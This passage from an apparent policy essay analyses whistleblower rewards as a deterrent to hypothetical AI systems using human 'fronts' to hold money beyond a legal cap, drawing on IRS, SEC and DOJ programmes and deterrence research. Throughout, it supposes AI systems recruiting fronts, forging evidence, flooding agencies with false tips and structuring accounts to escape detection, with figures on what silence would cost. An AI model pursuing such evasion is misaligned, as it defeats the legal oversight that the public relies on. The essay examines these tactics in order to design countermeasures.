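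The corporate pilot is stricter and excludes anyone who "meaningfully participated", including by knowingly profiting, unless the person was plainly among the least culpable in the group. The Department of Justice considers those it excludes for non-prosecution agreements. WHIP has the same exclusion, although the directive behind it called for encouraging disclosures from participants too, as A&O Shearman's *DOJ Launches Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program Offering Up-Front Rewards At Charging Stage* (2026) points out.

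The teacher could probably collect a full award under the IRS's test, since the AI devised the plan and recruited him. He would get nothing under the corporate pilot's rule, because he knowingly took $48,000. He would also have difficulty using the exception for the least culpable members of a group, since he is the only human in the arrangement.

Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, criticised the exclusion when the Justice Department first announced the pilot. In Whistleblower Network News' *DOJ to Launch Whistleblower Award Program*, he argues that reward laws have worked best when they led conspirators to turn in their associates, and that people understood this when Abraham Lincoln signed the False Claims Act in 1863. Kohn also represented Bradley Birkenfeld, the best-known example of a conspirator who did this.

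### Bradley Birkenfeld

Birkenfeld, an American, joined the Swiss bank UBS in Geneva in 2001. He helped rich Americans hide money from the IRS. UBS often used companies that existed only on paper to do this. He once carried a client's diamonds into the United States in a toothpaste tube. His biggest client was Igor Olenicoff, a Californian property developer with about $200 million offshore.

In 2005 Birkenfeld found an internal UBS policy that forbade much of what the bank was paying him to do. He suspected that if the authorities discovered what the bankers were doing, UBS would use the policy to blame them. He complained internally, resigned, and in 2007 took documents to the Justice Department, which refused him immunity. He also went to the IRS, the SEC and a Senate subcommittee.

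Prosecutors accused Birkenfeld of concealing his own work for Olenicoff, but Birkenfeld maintained that he had given the Senate Olenicoff's name. Agents arrested him at Boston's airport in May 2008, and he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to defraud the United States. At his sentencing, the prosecutor conceded that the government would probably not have discovered the scheme without him. The prosecutor still asked for 30 months in prison, and the judge sentenced him to 40. Olenicoff, who had hidden the money, paid $52 million and got probation.

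UBS agreed in 2009 to pay $780 million. It later agreed to a deal for the release of information on about 4,450 accounts. Birkenfeld left prison in August 2012 after about two and a half years. The next month the IRS awarded him $104 million, equal to 26 per cent of the roughly $400 million that UBS had paid towards unpaid tax.

Birkenfeld's conviction did not disqualify him, presumably because the IRS did not regard him as someone who had planned and initiated the scheme. Under the SEC's rule, a related conviction would have barred him from any award, and the Justice Department's pilot would probably have excluded him for profiting from the scheme. The case shows that a participant can receive a reward, but it gives others little encouragement to report. Birkenfeld couldn't have known when he went to the authorities that he would get $104 million, and his cooperation did not keep him out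 of prison.

The banker was also far more useful to the government than the teacher would be, because he could explain a system that served thousands of clients. The teacher can expose one account and perhaps the person who recruited him.

### Bills about AI whistleblowers

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report security vulnerabilities, AI-related breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond to a specific danger. Luskin explains that a worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and then go to court for reinstatement, double back pay and damages. Employers could not remove these rights by contract.

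Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending in November 2026, after Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent. The bill offers whistleblowers no rewards. Luskin says this is because Congress usually adds rewards when it passes overall standards for an industry, which it has not done for AI.

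If fronting for an AI became a federal crime, the bill would protect an engineer who noticed that her company's system was sending money to a stranger's account. It would not protect the teacher's former wife or his accountant, because neither works for an AI company.

Another proposal, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay people who report illegal exports of AI chips. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced it in April 2025, and that version offered 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected. The bill is closer to what a fronting law would need, because it concerns hidden dealings in a resource that AI systems depend on, and the informant could be a shipping clerk or a warehouse manager rather than an AI researcher.

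### A programme for AI fronting

A fronting law would need informants from outside the AI industry, and they would have very different kinds of evidence.

| Informant | Possible evidence | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The front | Messages from the AI, payment records, the promise to hand over the money | Has to confess to a crime |
| A relative or former spouse | Household bank statements, conversations, unexplained income | May know that something is wrong but not that an AI is behind it |
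| An accountant | Business income from strangers, trades that the client can't explain | Duties of confidentiality |
| Bank or brokerage staff | Login times, devices that several customers share | The job already requires them to look |
| A seller of computing power | A retired customer who rents a thousand processors | Loses a good customer by reporting |
| Another AI system | Contracts or payment instructions from the AI principal | Cannot own a reward under current law, and could forge evidence |

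The agency should accept partial evidence. For example, the former wife of a teacher who fronts for an AI may know only that he can't explain his trades and receives $2,000 a month from someone he has never met. Her tip should qualify for a reward if it leads investigators to the AI. A person who uses software to find suspicious patterns in public records should also qualify, as they could under the corporate whistleblower pilot programme's rule on independent analysis.

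Another AI system acting as an informant does not fit existing programmes, which pay individuals. The corporate pilot expressly excludes companies. A future law that let AI systems own property could also let them collect rewards, but an AI already at its cap could not accept the money. The law would have to exempt the reward from the cap or pay it in some other form.

The reward should be a percentage of everything the state collects because of the tip. That would include the forfeited account, any linked accounts that investigators find through it, and fines collected from the AI's openly held assets. At 20 per cent, the former wife would receive $600,000 from the teacher's $3 million. The fines matter most if the AI empties the account first, because she would still receive $600,000 if a court fined the AI $3 million and collected it. Where AI systems can't own anything, there would be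 no openly held assets from which to collect a fine.

A $1 million minimum would be a mistake. If a recruiter gave thirty teachers $90,000 each, one teacher's former wife would know about only $90,000 and would earn nothing by reporting it. Without a minimum, she would get $18,000 for that account, and more if her report led to the others.

The forfeiture could take years to become final, so the agency could pay part of the reward when it seizes the money. Paying a fixed sum like WHIP's at that point would be risky. Two friends who expected a light penalty for a small account could put $500 in one, let an AI agent control it, and have one report the other for $10,000. An advance of, say, 5 per cent of the amount seized would make this pointless, because they would lose $500 and get back $25.

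Anonymity would protect informants less than it does in a large company. The corporate pilot promises confidentiality only until the law requires disclosure to a defendant, and if only two people knew about the account, the AI could probably guess who reported it. The usual protections against retaliation concern jobs, but a former wife might worry more about threats or the release of private messages. The agency would therefore have to offer practical protection, including help securing her accounts.

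Fronts themselves should be able to collect some reward for reporting. The IRS's test, which reduces awards for people who planned the scheme, would need changing, because an AI will often have done the planning and nearly every human front would escape a reduction. A better rule would exclude people who recruited others, make fronts give up their pay, and reduce their reward for each year they kept quiet. Fronts would also need some assurance about prosecution before they came forward, because Birkenfeld's experience would worry any lawyer advising them.

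Paying people who took part in the offence is unattractive, but a programme that excludes them may have no informant. The SEC and the IRS can often rely on bookkeepers, analysts and managers who each see part of what their firm is doing. But a teacher who lives alone, does his own taxes and lets an AI make every trade may be the only person who knows about the arrangement.

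## What the evidence says about rewards

A reward could reduce fronting by persuading someone who knows about an account to report it, and the risk of being reported could discourage people from fronting. Economists have looked for both effects, mostly in companies.

### Whether money brings informants forward

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined how fraud at large American companies is discovered. From 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004, the researchers excluded small companies, foreign companies and cases that looked frivolous, leaving 216. They then searched about 800 news articles per case to identify the person or organisation that brought each case to light. Employees did so in 17 per cent of cases, auditors in 10 per cent and the SEC in 7 per cent.

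Health care offers a rough test of rewards because the government pays for much of it, so informants can often earn a share of the money recovered under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care and 14 per cent in other industries. The gap remained when Dyck and colleagues controlled for regulation and the number of management layers in each industry's firms. But the percentages imply only about 17 health-care cases, and employees exposed seven of them, so a few different cases would have changed the result a lot.

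Legal protection for employees who report fraud seems to have achieved less than rewards. Congress strengthened it for public companies in 2002, and the share of frauds that employees exposed then fell from 18 to 13 per cent. But this is weak evidence against protection, because auditors became much more active at the same time, which would lower the employees' share even if employees reported as often as before.

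Auditors also risk losing business when they report fraud. Half of those who exposed a client's fraud lost the client soon afterwards, compared with about 15 per cent when somebody else exposed the fraud. An accountant who reports a client for fronting for an AI system will almost certainly lose that client, so a reward would have to be worth more to her than the client's fees.

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) came closer to a controlled experiment. The study covered more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012. During those years, three appeals-court decisions increased what informants could expect to gain, each in only one region. Informants in the affected regions filed 6.9 per cent more lawsuits than they otherwise would have.

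The extra lawsuits don't seem to have been meritless. The Justice Department spent 36.5 per cent longer investigating the average case, and the share of cases that ended in a settlement rose by 3 per cent. The longer investigations are ambiguous evidence of merit, since a confusing case can take as long as a good one. The rise in settlements is better evidence, but it was small.

Dey and colleagues also traced what happened to up to 1,168 informants. More than a third said in their lawsuits that their employer had fired them. Their long-term income was about $6,500 a year lower than that of similar colleagues. The expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover that loss for more than 20 years. The income figures are rough because they are based on the median income in each person's neighbourhood. Rewards also varied a lot. In a 2019 version of the study, Dey and colleagues reported that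 only 30 per cent of the lawsuits ended in a settlement.

### Whether the risk of a report deters

*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde, 2017) compared companies that had faced whistleblowing allegations with similar companies that had not. According to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*, Wilde found 317 public companies whose employees had complained to the Labor Department of retaliation between 2003 and 2010. After the allegation, these companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively, and the improvement lasted at least two years beyond the year of the allegation.

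Wilde suggests in Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference* that a complaint makes managers expect closer attention from regulators. His sample leaves out employees who reported something and suffered no retaliation. Employees may also be most likely to complain when a company is at its worst, in which case some improvement would have followed anyway. The managers were also reacting to a report already made. A report comes too late to deter the person reported, so a fronting law needs people to fear being reported before they front.

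In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee (2022) tested for this kind of fear. The SEC's reward programme began in 2011 and covered all public companies at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison. But some companies already faced a similar risk because a state pension fund owned their shares and the state's false-claims law was broad enough that an informant could earn a reward for exposing accounting fraud.

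Berger and Lee therefore compared these companies with others for which the risk was new. They estimate that the SEC's programme reduced the probability of fraud at the newly exposed companies by 12 to 22 per cent, depending on the statistical model. The sample had more than 1,800 companies and ran from 2008 to 2014, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*

Berger and Lee could not observe fraud directly, which is the main weakness of their study. They used the F-score, a formula that predicts misstatements from features of a company's accounts and financing, such as how it records income it has not yet received and whether it is raising money. A lower score might mean less fraud, or that honest companies became more cautious. They also did not assess what the programme cost.

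Rewards also appear to deter tax avoidance. In 2010 New York extended its rewards to people who report companies for underpaying state income tax. In *The Deterrence Effects of Tax Whistleblower Laws*, Lee, Ng and colleagues (2025) studied companies exposed to New York and neighbouring states and found that the law reduced state tax avoidance. Kowatek's *Tax Whistleblower Law Proves Highly Effective at Reducing Corporate Tax Avoidance* reports a 7.1 per cent increase in companies' effective state tax rates. The effect was larger at companies that granted fewer stock options, perhaps because their employees had less to lose if the share price fell.

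Some companies may have avoided the law instead. Blumberg's *Protecting Tax Whistleblowers Pays Off* reports that companies with little business in New York reduced their number of establishments there. An AI could similarly look for fronts in countries that pay no rewards.

The largest estimate of deterrence comes from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for people over 65 and disabled people. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, examined four groups of successful whistleblower lawsuits against health-care providers. For each group, he compared Medicare's spending on the disputed item with spending on a mix of similar care that the lawsuits did not affect. He estimated that the lawsuits saved Medicare $18.9 billion over five years, about ten times the $1.9 billion in settlements.

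Nearly all of this saving came from one group of lawsuits about "outlier payments", the extra money that Medicare pays hospitals for unusually expensive patients. Marginal Revolution's *Privatizing Law Enforcement* (2025) quotes Leder-Luis's estimate of $17.46 billion for that group. The other three groups together saved about $1.4 billion on settlements of about $1 billion, which is still a good return but a much smaller one. Medicare also tightened its rules on outlier payments in 2003, which probably accounts for part of the saving. Leder-Luis chose large, successful lawsuits and did not estimate what would have happened without a reward law.

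### The leak from a Liechtenstein bank

Offshore bank accounts are a closer parallel to fronting because people use them to hide who owns money. In 2002 Heinrich Kieber, a computer technician at LGT Bank in Liechtenstein, copied the bank's customer files. He later sold German intelligence a disc of information about the German customers for around €4.2 million. The public learned of the leak on 14 February 2008, when police raided the premises of Klaus Zumwinkel, the chief executive of Deutsche Post.

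Johannesen and Stolper believe this was the first data leak from a tax haven. *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (2017) compares foreign-owned deposits in 15 havens with those in 23 other banking centres. Deposits in the two groups had grown at a similar rate before the leak. In the first quarter of 2008, they kept growing quickly in the other centres but hardly grew in the havens, which opened a gap of more than 10 percentage points.

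The financial crisis probably does not explain the gap, because no similar gap appeared in the deposits that banks hold with each other, which presumably have nothing to do with tax evasion. The American cases against Swiss banks cannot explain it either, since they began six months later. Investors also seem to have thought that the leak would hurt banks that helped tax evaders. Over four days, shares in Swiss banks with known links to evasion did 2.2 per cent worse than normal, and shares in those that American prosecutors later investigated did 6.1 per cent worse.

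Later leaks had much less effect. Johannesen and Stolper looked at 12 more leaks or new disclosures, including the Panama Papers, and found that haven deposits fell by only about 2.5 points relative to other centres. They think account holders learned from the first leak that leaks could happen, and so learned little from later ones. If so, an agency that enforces a fronting law should widely publicize its first successful tip.

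The deposit figures do not show where the missing money went. Some customers may have declared it to the tax authorities, but others may have bought shares or hidden it better. Kieber also exposed hundreds of people at once, which is much more frightening than one woman reporting her former husband.

### Invented reports

Rewards might tempt people to make false accusations. British financial regulators advised Parliament against rewards in 2014, partly because they feared malicious reports and entrapment. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016) weighs the risk of false reports against what honest informants stand to lose by reporting. A larger reward makes up for that loss for more of them but makes lying more attractive, so there is a case for smaller rewards where evidence is easy to invent.

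False reports also weaken deterrence. Suppose a front has a 15 per cent chance of punishment and an innocent person with an AI-run account has a 1 per cent chance. Agreeing to front then adds 14 percentage points to a person's risk. If invented evidence raises the innocent person's chance to 10 per cent, fronting adds only five points, so people have less reason to refuse.

*Whistleblower protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) studied false reports in a laboratory experiment that offered participants playing employees protection from dismissal, not cash. When protection was easy to get, the employees made more true reports and more false ones. Those playing prosecutors then had less reason to investigate, which weakened deterrence. The problem was smaller when protection depended on evidence of actual wrongdoing.

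Evidence from real lawsuits is more reassuring. Dyck and colleagues found that a smaller share of lawsuits were frivolous in health care than in other industries, and Dey and colleagues found that larger rewards led to slightly more settlements. In *Myths and numbers on whistleblower rewards*, Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021) reviewed common claims about rewards and concluded that many of the objections lacked evidence or contradicted research findings. In another review, *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, Spagnolo and Nyreröd call the evidence on reward programmes "rather encouraging".

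This is a fair point about companies, although a settlement does not prove that an accusation was true. Fronting cases would be easier to fake. If a woman lets an AI agent invest her savings, an AI system could fabricate two years of messages in which she promises to hold the money for the agent. Investigators would have to check the messages against records that the informant cannot change, such as the broker's login history, before seizing her savings.

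### Money and moral motives

Some people report wrongdoing because they think they should, and an offer of money might discourage them. Economists call this crowding out. Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The Incentives Matrix*, asked more than 2,000 employees how they would respond to misconduct under different legal rules. In some of the situations, a monetary reward made employees less likely to say they would report. But the questions were hypothetical, and people may care more about money than they think.

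*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment with real payments. Participants could report law-breaking that benefited their simulated company and harmed the public. In some versions they could earn a reward, and in some the public could express approval or disapproval. Rewards made people more likely to report and did not substantially crowd out the influence of public opinion.

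Public opinion encouraged reporting when people understood the harm and discouraged it when they did not. Few people would understand what harm the teacher's account does, so his former wife might face more disapproval than praise for reporting him. Money would probably matter more in her case than in a case about unsafe medicine.

Informants often play down the reward. For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010), Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello interviewed 26 people who had exposed fraud by drug companies. All of them said the reward had not motivated them to sue. They had an obvious reason to say so, and even if they were telling the truth, the prospect of a share in the recovery may have persuaded their lawyers to take the cases.

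### Waiting for the sanction to grow

If a reward is a percentage of what the state collects, an informant may gain by waiting. Depoorter and De Mot (2006) made this argument about the False Claims Act in *Whistle Blowing*. Suppose the teacher's account grows from $3 million to $4.5 million over the next year. With a 20 per cent reward, waiting would raise his former wife's share from $600,000 to $900,000. She would gain on average by waiting if she thinks the chance of losing the reward in the meantime is less than one in three.

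An informant in a company has to worry that a colleague might report first. The False Claims Act generally bars a second informant from suing over the same facts, and the SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay. These rules are hard to evaluate because often only the informant knows when she discovered the fraud.

Competition would do little to make a whistleblower report quickly if she were the only person who knew about the account. She might still do so because the AI could move the money at any time. The law could also cut her reward by a third for each year of delay, which would remove the $300,000 she gains by waiting. But someone who had already known for three years would then get nothing and have no financial reason to come forward. A smaller cut with a minimum reward would be better.

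### Tips written with AI

Some informants sent large numbers of tips even before AI became good at writing them. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* reports that two people sent the SEC about 14,000 tips in fiscal year 2024, while everyone else together sent about 11,000. In the Berkman Klein Center's *The SEC Whistleblower Program Is Dominating Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders warn that AI could greatly increase the number of tips and make the programme less efficient.

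By 2026, lawyers were describing a similar problem with the False Claims Act. Bantz (2026), in *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave*, reports that informants filed 1,297 new lawsuits in 2025, up from the previous record of 980 in 2024. The Justice Department attributes nearly half of all filings since 2024 to "data miners", outsiders who search public data for signs of fraud.

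Scott Marrah, a lawyer at Reed Smith, told Bantz that complaints that would once have been a paragraph long now run 10 or 20 pages with citations, and that AI is clearly helping to write them. Gejaa Gobena, a former federal fraud prosecutor, said his old colleagues were "being deluged". Both now work for large law firms, and some of the defence lawyers Bantz interviewed said the lawsuits were bringing them more business. Lawyers for whistleblowers were more optimistic, telling Jarvis in November that AI was causing a surge of tips that might eventually produce "compelling" cases.

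The total number of tips to the SEC did not surge in fiscal 2025. The law firm Outten & Golden puts it at about 27,000, compared with about 25,000 the year before. But two people can change the total by thousands, so it is a weak indicator of how many informants use AI.

The Justice Department still wants tips from data miners if their methods are reliable. Its FOCUS initiative, launched in April 2026, invites them to explain how they find good cases. The SEC can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five claimants in fiscal 2025. These bans do not stop someone who sends thousands of tips but never claims an award. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) suggests that closer scrutiny of claims may be one reason awards fell in fiscal 2025.

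The SEC receives more than 45,000 tips, complaints and referrals a year. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight* proposes that generative AI could sort them by how specific and verifiable they are. This would help with vague complaints, but an AI that writes false tips can easily include names, dates and account numbers.

Programmes can also filter out weak tips by making informants do more of the work. Casey and Niblett's *Noise Reduction* compares programmes run by agencies with the False Claims Act, under which informants file their own lawsuits. Informants who have to pay for a lawsuit have a reason to drop a weak case. AI reduces this advantage because it makes long, plausible complaints cheap to produce.

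An AI system that uses a front would have its own reason to flood the agency with false tips. Suppose the agency receives 10,000 tips a year, 100 of them true, and can investigate 1,000. If it chose at random, it would find about ten fronts. If AI systems sent another 90,000 false tips that looked just as good, it would find about one. The agency could accept tips only from people who prove their identity, or from lawyers who have checked it for them. This would stop most of the flood and still let informants remain anonymous, but some informants, such as a front's former wife, might not bother if they had to find a lawyer first.

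### One person with one account

Most of the evidence comes from organisations where many people could have reported the wrongdoing. Suppose 50 employees know about a fraud and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 64 per cent. If a reward doubles each person's chance, that figure rises to 87 per cent. If the teacher's former wife is the only person who knows about his account, the same reward raises the chance of a report from 2 to 4 per cent.

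She may be more willing to report than an employee, since she has no job to lose and may be angry with him. But she probably has less evidence. Kieber had the bank's customer records, while she may have only a few old statements and her memory of a conversation.

The results on deterrence may not carry over either. Companies that feared a report could tighten their accounting or pay more tax, whereas an AI could respond by recruiting people who live alone. Rewards might then reduce the number of fronts but make the remaining ones harder to find.

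The evidence is more relevant to a recruiter who manages thirty teachers. He has to keep records of them all, he may have an assistant, and any teacher could report him. Rewards could make such a recruiter risky for an AI to use, and the AI would then have to find and manage each front separately.

None of these studies tested whether a reward would persuade a front to turn himself in. That question matters most when nobody else knows about the account. The nearest evidence is from Dyck and colleagues, who judged that a wish to avoid legal liability was relevant in 35 per cent of the cases where they examined employees' motives. The teacher might care more about staying out of prison than about a share of the $3 million.

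## Whether fronting can be made a losing bargain

The research on rewards doesn't settle whether a front would turn himself in. But we can calculate what an AI system would have to pay someone to front for it and stay silent, and how much each deterrent would raise that price. All the figures in the worked example below are invented.

### The front's choice

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) treated crime as an ordinary economic choice. A person commits an offence if she expects to benefit more from it than from any other use of her time and money. Offenders can have the same motives as other people and differ only in what they stand to gain and lose.

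Suppose an AI asks a surveyor to hold $50 million for it. Her decision depends on three quantities.

- *w* is her total pay, which she loses if investigators catch her.
- *p* is the detection probability, meaning the chance that the authorities catch and punish her.
- *S* is what the punishment would cost her in money, including the fine, the time in prison and the criminal record.

Becker puts a price on prison by adding a person's lost earnings to the value she places on her lost freedom, so the same sentence costs more to someone who could earn more outside. If nobody catches the surveyor, she keeps *w*. If somebody does, she loses *w* and suffers *S*. Fronting therefore pays on average if

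> (1 − *p*)*w* > *pS*

Her break-even pay is *pS*/(1 − *p*). If *S* is $1.5 million and *p* is 5 per cent, this is about $79,000. The AI could easily afford that, since it is less than 0.2 per cent of the $50 million she is hiding for it.

Tougher enforcement of the usual kind changes this only a little. Doubling the punishment raises her price to $158,000. Doubling the detection probability raises it slightly more, to $167,000, because she also loses her pay more often. Doing both raises it to $333,000.

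Since the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment are nearly interchangeable in the formula, a government might raise whichever is cheaper to raise. Becker pointed out that catching people costs money, so if offenders cared only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy would be to catch almost nobody and punish those few enormously. But he inferred that offenders on balance like taking risks, because studies of seven serious crimes in the United States had found that the chance of conviction usually affected crime more than the size of the punishment did.

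### Certainty against severity

Later research supports the finding, though not necessarily Becker's explanation of it. In *Deterrence*, Nagin identifies five studies of imprisonment he considers convincing, only two of which found that the threat of prison changed behaviour.

One study examined California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. The researchers compared people who had two strikes with people who had one strike and had been tried for a second qualifying crime but convicted of a lesser one. Arrest rates were about 20 per cent lower among those with two strikes. The cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

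The other was a randomised trial on unpaid court fines. The threat of a short but nearly certain jail term gave people a powerful incentive to pay, which suggests that a modest punishment can work if people expect it.

The remaining three studies found no clear effect. Richmond, Virginia, sent felons who committed gun crimes to federal court, where sentences were much longer, but researchers who compared the city with similar ones saw no apparent effect on gun homicide. In Florida, offending did not drop noticeably when people turned 18 and became liable to adult punishment. In a national survey, young men who reached adulthood rated their chance of being jailed for stealing a car 5.2 percentage points higher than before, but there was no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing.

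Nagin finds much stronger evidence that more police, or better-placed police, reduce crime. He concludes that the likelihood of arrest deters people more than the severity of the punishment. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from the research agency of the U.S. Justice Department, reaches the same conclusion, but it summarises an earlier review by Nagin and so isn't independent support.

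Informal sanctions may explain the difference. Someone who is arrested can lose her friends, her job and her standing, whatever the court later decides. These losses could be especially large for a surveyor with a professional licence and a clean record, so her *S* may be high even if the likely sentence is probation.

The police evidence transfers less easily to fronting. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, but fraud changed less. Nagin thinks police deter mainly as sentinels, whose visible presence stops people from trying. Police don't patrol brokerage accounts, and the nearest equivalent is probably the broker who asks a new customer whether an AI controls the money.

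Money is probably still better spent on detection than on longer sentences, but with either, a rich AI could still afford to hire fronts. Even if the authorities caught half of all fronts, the surveyor would do it for $1.5 million, only 3 per cent of what she hides.

### More people who could report her

One way to raise the detection probability is to encourage reports from people who know about the account. Let *a* be the chance that an audit exposes the surveyor, *n* the number of insiders, and *q* the chance that any one of them reports her. If these chances are independent, she escapes only if the audit misses her and every insider stays quiet, so

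> *p* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

Suppose her husband, her accountant and a clerk at the broker all know, and each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting her. Combined with a 5 per cent chance of an audit, this raises *p* to about 31 per cent and her break-even pay from $79,000 to about $666,000.

Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015) use nearly the same formula in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* to explain why large companies rarely help their staff hide wages from the tax authorities. Any employee might reveal the true accounts after a quarrel, out of conscience or by mistake, and with enough employees, somebody probably will. A company that expects this will not try to cheat, even if audits are rare and fines are low.

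The tax data fit this explanation. Kleven and colleagues cite an American estimate that people fail to report 56 per cent of income when nobody else reports it to the tax authorities, and less than 5 per cent when an employer, bank or similar institution reports most of it. Randomised audits in Denmark also found less evasion at firms with more employees. Large firms differ from small ones in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of having more potential informants.

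The same model suggests that an AI would respond by letting fewer people know. If only the people whose income is hidden know about the cheating, the firm does best to limit it to a few highly paid people. Kleven and colleagues think this is why big companies that evade tax tend to use shelters that only some key accountants understand. A company needs accurate records that many staff can use, but an AI can keep the accounts itself and tell nobody except the surveyor, which brings her price back down to $79,000.

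### Paying the front to report

If the surveyor is the only person who knows about the fronting, the state has to persuade her to report it. Suppose it offers immunity but no reward to any front who reports. She would give up her pay and be back where she started. She agreed to front because she expected to do better than that, so immunity alone gives her no reason to report unless something has changed, for example if she hears that investigators are asking about her.

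Now add a reward. Let *A* be the assets she hides and *b* the share of them that the state pays her. She gains *bA* by reporting, so she should stay silent only if

> *w* ≥ (*bA* + *pS*)/(1 − *p*)

With a 20 per cent reward and the original 5 per cent chance of detection, her price is about $10.6 million, 134 times what it was without the reward.

| Hidden assets | Lowest pay with punishment only | Lowest pay with punishment and a 20% reward |
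|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | $79,000 | $98,000 |
| $5 million | $79,000 | $1.13 million |
| $50 million | $79,000 | $10.6 million |
| $500 million | $79,000 | $105 million |

The punishment costs the surveyor the same whether she hides $5 million or $500 million. A judge could order her to pay more in the larger case, but the state can't collect more than she has. The reward grows in proportion to the hidden assets, so the AI always has to offer her more than a fifth of them.

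Punishment matters more for small accounts. At $90,000, the lowest pay she should accept with both deterrents in place is more than the account contains, so the arrangement is pointless. The reward contributes more to this minimum than the punishment does once the account exceeds *pS*/*b*, or $375,000 in this example. At $50 million, abolishing the punishment would lower the minimum by only about $79,000.

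This probably overstates how much punishment deters fronting for small accounts. Two of the three Georgia men who lent their identities to North Korean workers got probation, and prosecutors may ignore a $90,000 account. A realistic *pS* for such a front could be a small fraction of $75,000.

### Whether the AI still gains

The AI can afford to pay $10.6 million. It would still have $39.4 million if nobody catches the surveyor, for an expected value of about $37.4 million. An AI already at its cap may have no lawful way to keep any of this money, so the arrangement is still a good bargain for it. With one front and no fine on the AI's other assets, the reward would have to reach about 95 per cent of the hidden money to make fronting unprofitable.

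A moderate whistleblower reward can make fronting a losing bargain if several people have to know about it. Kleven and colleagues show that if the state pays informants a share δ of what it recovers, a firm can't sustain tax evasion once it has more than 1/δ employees. At least one employee must get no more than an equal share of the hidden money, and in a firm that size the reward is worth more than that, so that employee gains by reporting. With a 20 per cent reward, evasion fails once there are more than five employees.

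The limit for fronting is slightly lower because the AI must also allow for audits. If the surveyor and three insiders could each claim the full reward by reporting first, the AI would have to pay them about $42.2 million in total. A fourth insider would raise this to $52.7 million, which is more than the AI is hiding. If the reward rate were 30 per cent, the highest in the existing programmes, the AI could afford to silence three people but not four.

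Kleven and colleagues also consider a person who hides her own income and whom the state can catch only through a tip. No scheme will make her tell the truth. The state is in a better position with the surveyor, because the surveyor would be giving up the AI's money rather than her own.

### Dividing the assets

Using more fronts doesn't reduce the total an AI has to pay to outbid the reward. If it divides the $50 million equally among *k* people, each can claim only *bA*/*k*, but the AI has to outbid that amount *k* times. It also has to compensate every additional front for the risk of punishment.

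A minimum case size changes this. If the state pays nothing on cases below $1 million, the AI can use 51 fronts who each hold about $980,000. None of them could earn a reward, so each would accept $79,000.

| Arrangement for hiding $50 million | Total pay |
|---|---|
| 1 front, no minimum | $10.6 million |
| 51 fronts, no minimum | $14.6 million |
| 51 fronts, rewards only from $1 million | $4.0 million |
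| 26 fronts, rewards only from $2 million | $2.1 million |

Agencies reasonably set minimums to avoid processing thousands of small claims. In this example a minimum below about $375,000 would do no harm, because the AI would need so many fronts that compensating them for the risk of punishment would cost more than outbidding the reward. The law could also apply the minimum to the combined total of linked accounts, but this would help only if a front's information led investigators to the other accounts, which a careful AI would prevent.

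The table leaves out the risk that someone will report the AI's offer, which grows with the number of people it approaches. If each of the 51 people has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the offer, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one does. Many people would also refuse, so the AI would have to approach more than 51.

The AI could instead keep the balance low. Suppose it passes $50 million through the surveyor's account over several years, spending the money on computing power as it arrives, so that the account never holds more than $500,000. A reward based on the balance would be worth at most $100,000, and her price would fall to about $184,000. The state could prevent this only by also basing the reward on fines, and only if the AI had enough assets in the open to pay them.

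### Risk, instalments and doubt

So far the surveyor has cared only about average outcomes. Suppose instead that she already has $2 million and dislikes risk, valuing her wealth in proportion to its square root. Her price rises from $79,000 to $107,000 with punishment alone, and from $10.6 million to $11.0 million with the reward. If she enjoys risk, both prices fall. Her attitude to risk therefore affects her price much less than the reward does.

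The timing of her pay matters more. Suppose the AI pays the $10.6 million in equal monthly instalments over ten years. If she must give up her past pay when she reports, she always compares the full $10.6 million with the $10 million reward. If she can keep what she has already received, after five years she has only $5.3 million left to collect and does much better by reporting. To prevent this, the AI would have to hold back more than $10 million until the end. Making fronts surrender their past pay therefore reduces what the AI must spend to keep them silent, even though the rule seems fair.

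She also has to trust the AI to make a large final payment, because she can't sue it over an illegal agreement. If she thinks there is only a 50% chance that it will pay, she should demand a promise of about $21 million. But the reward gives her a way to enforce the promise, since she can threaten to report if the AI stops paying. In laboratory experiments on cartels, participants have reported partners to the authorities to punish them for breaking an agreement.

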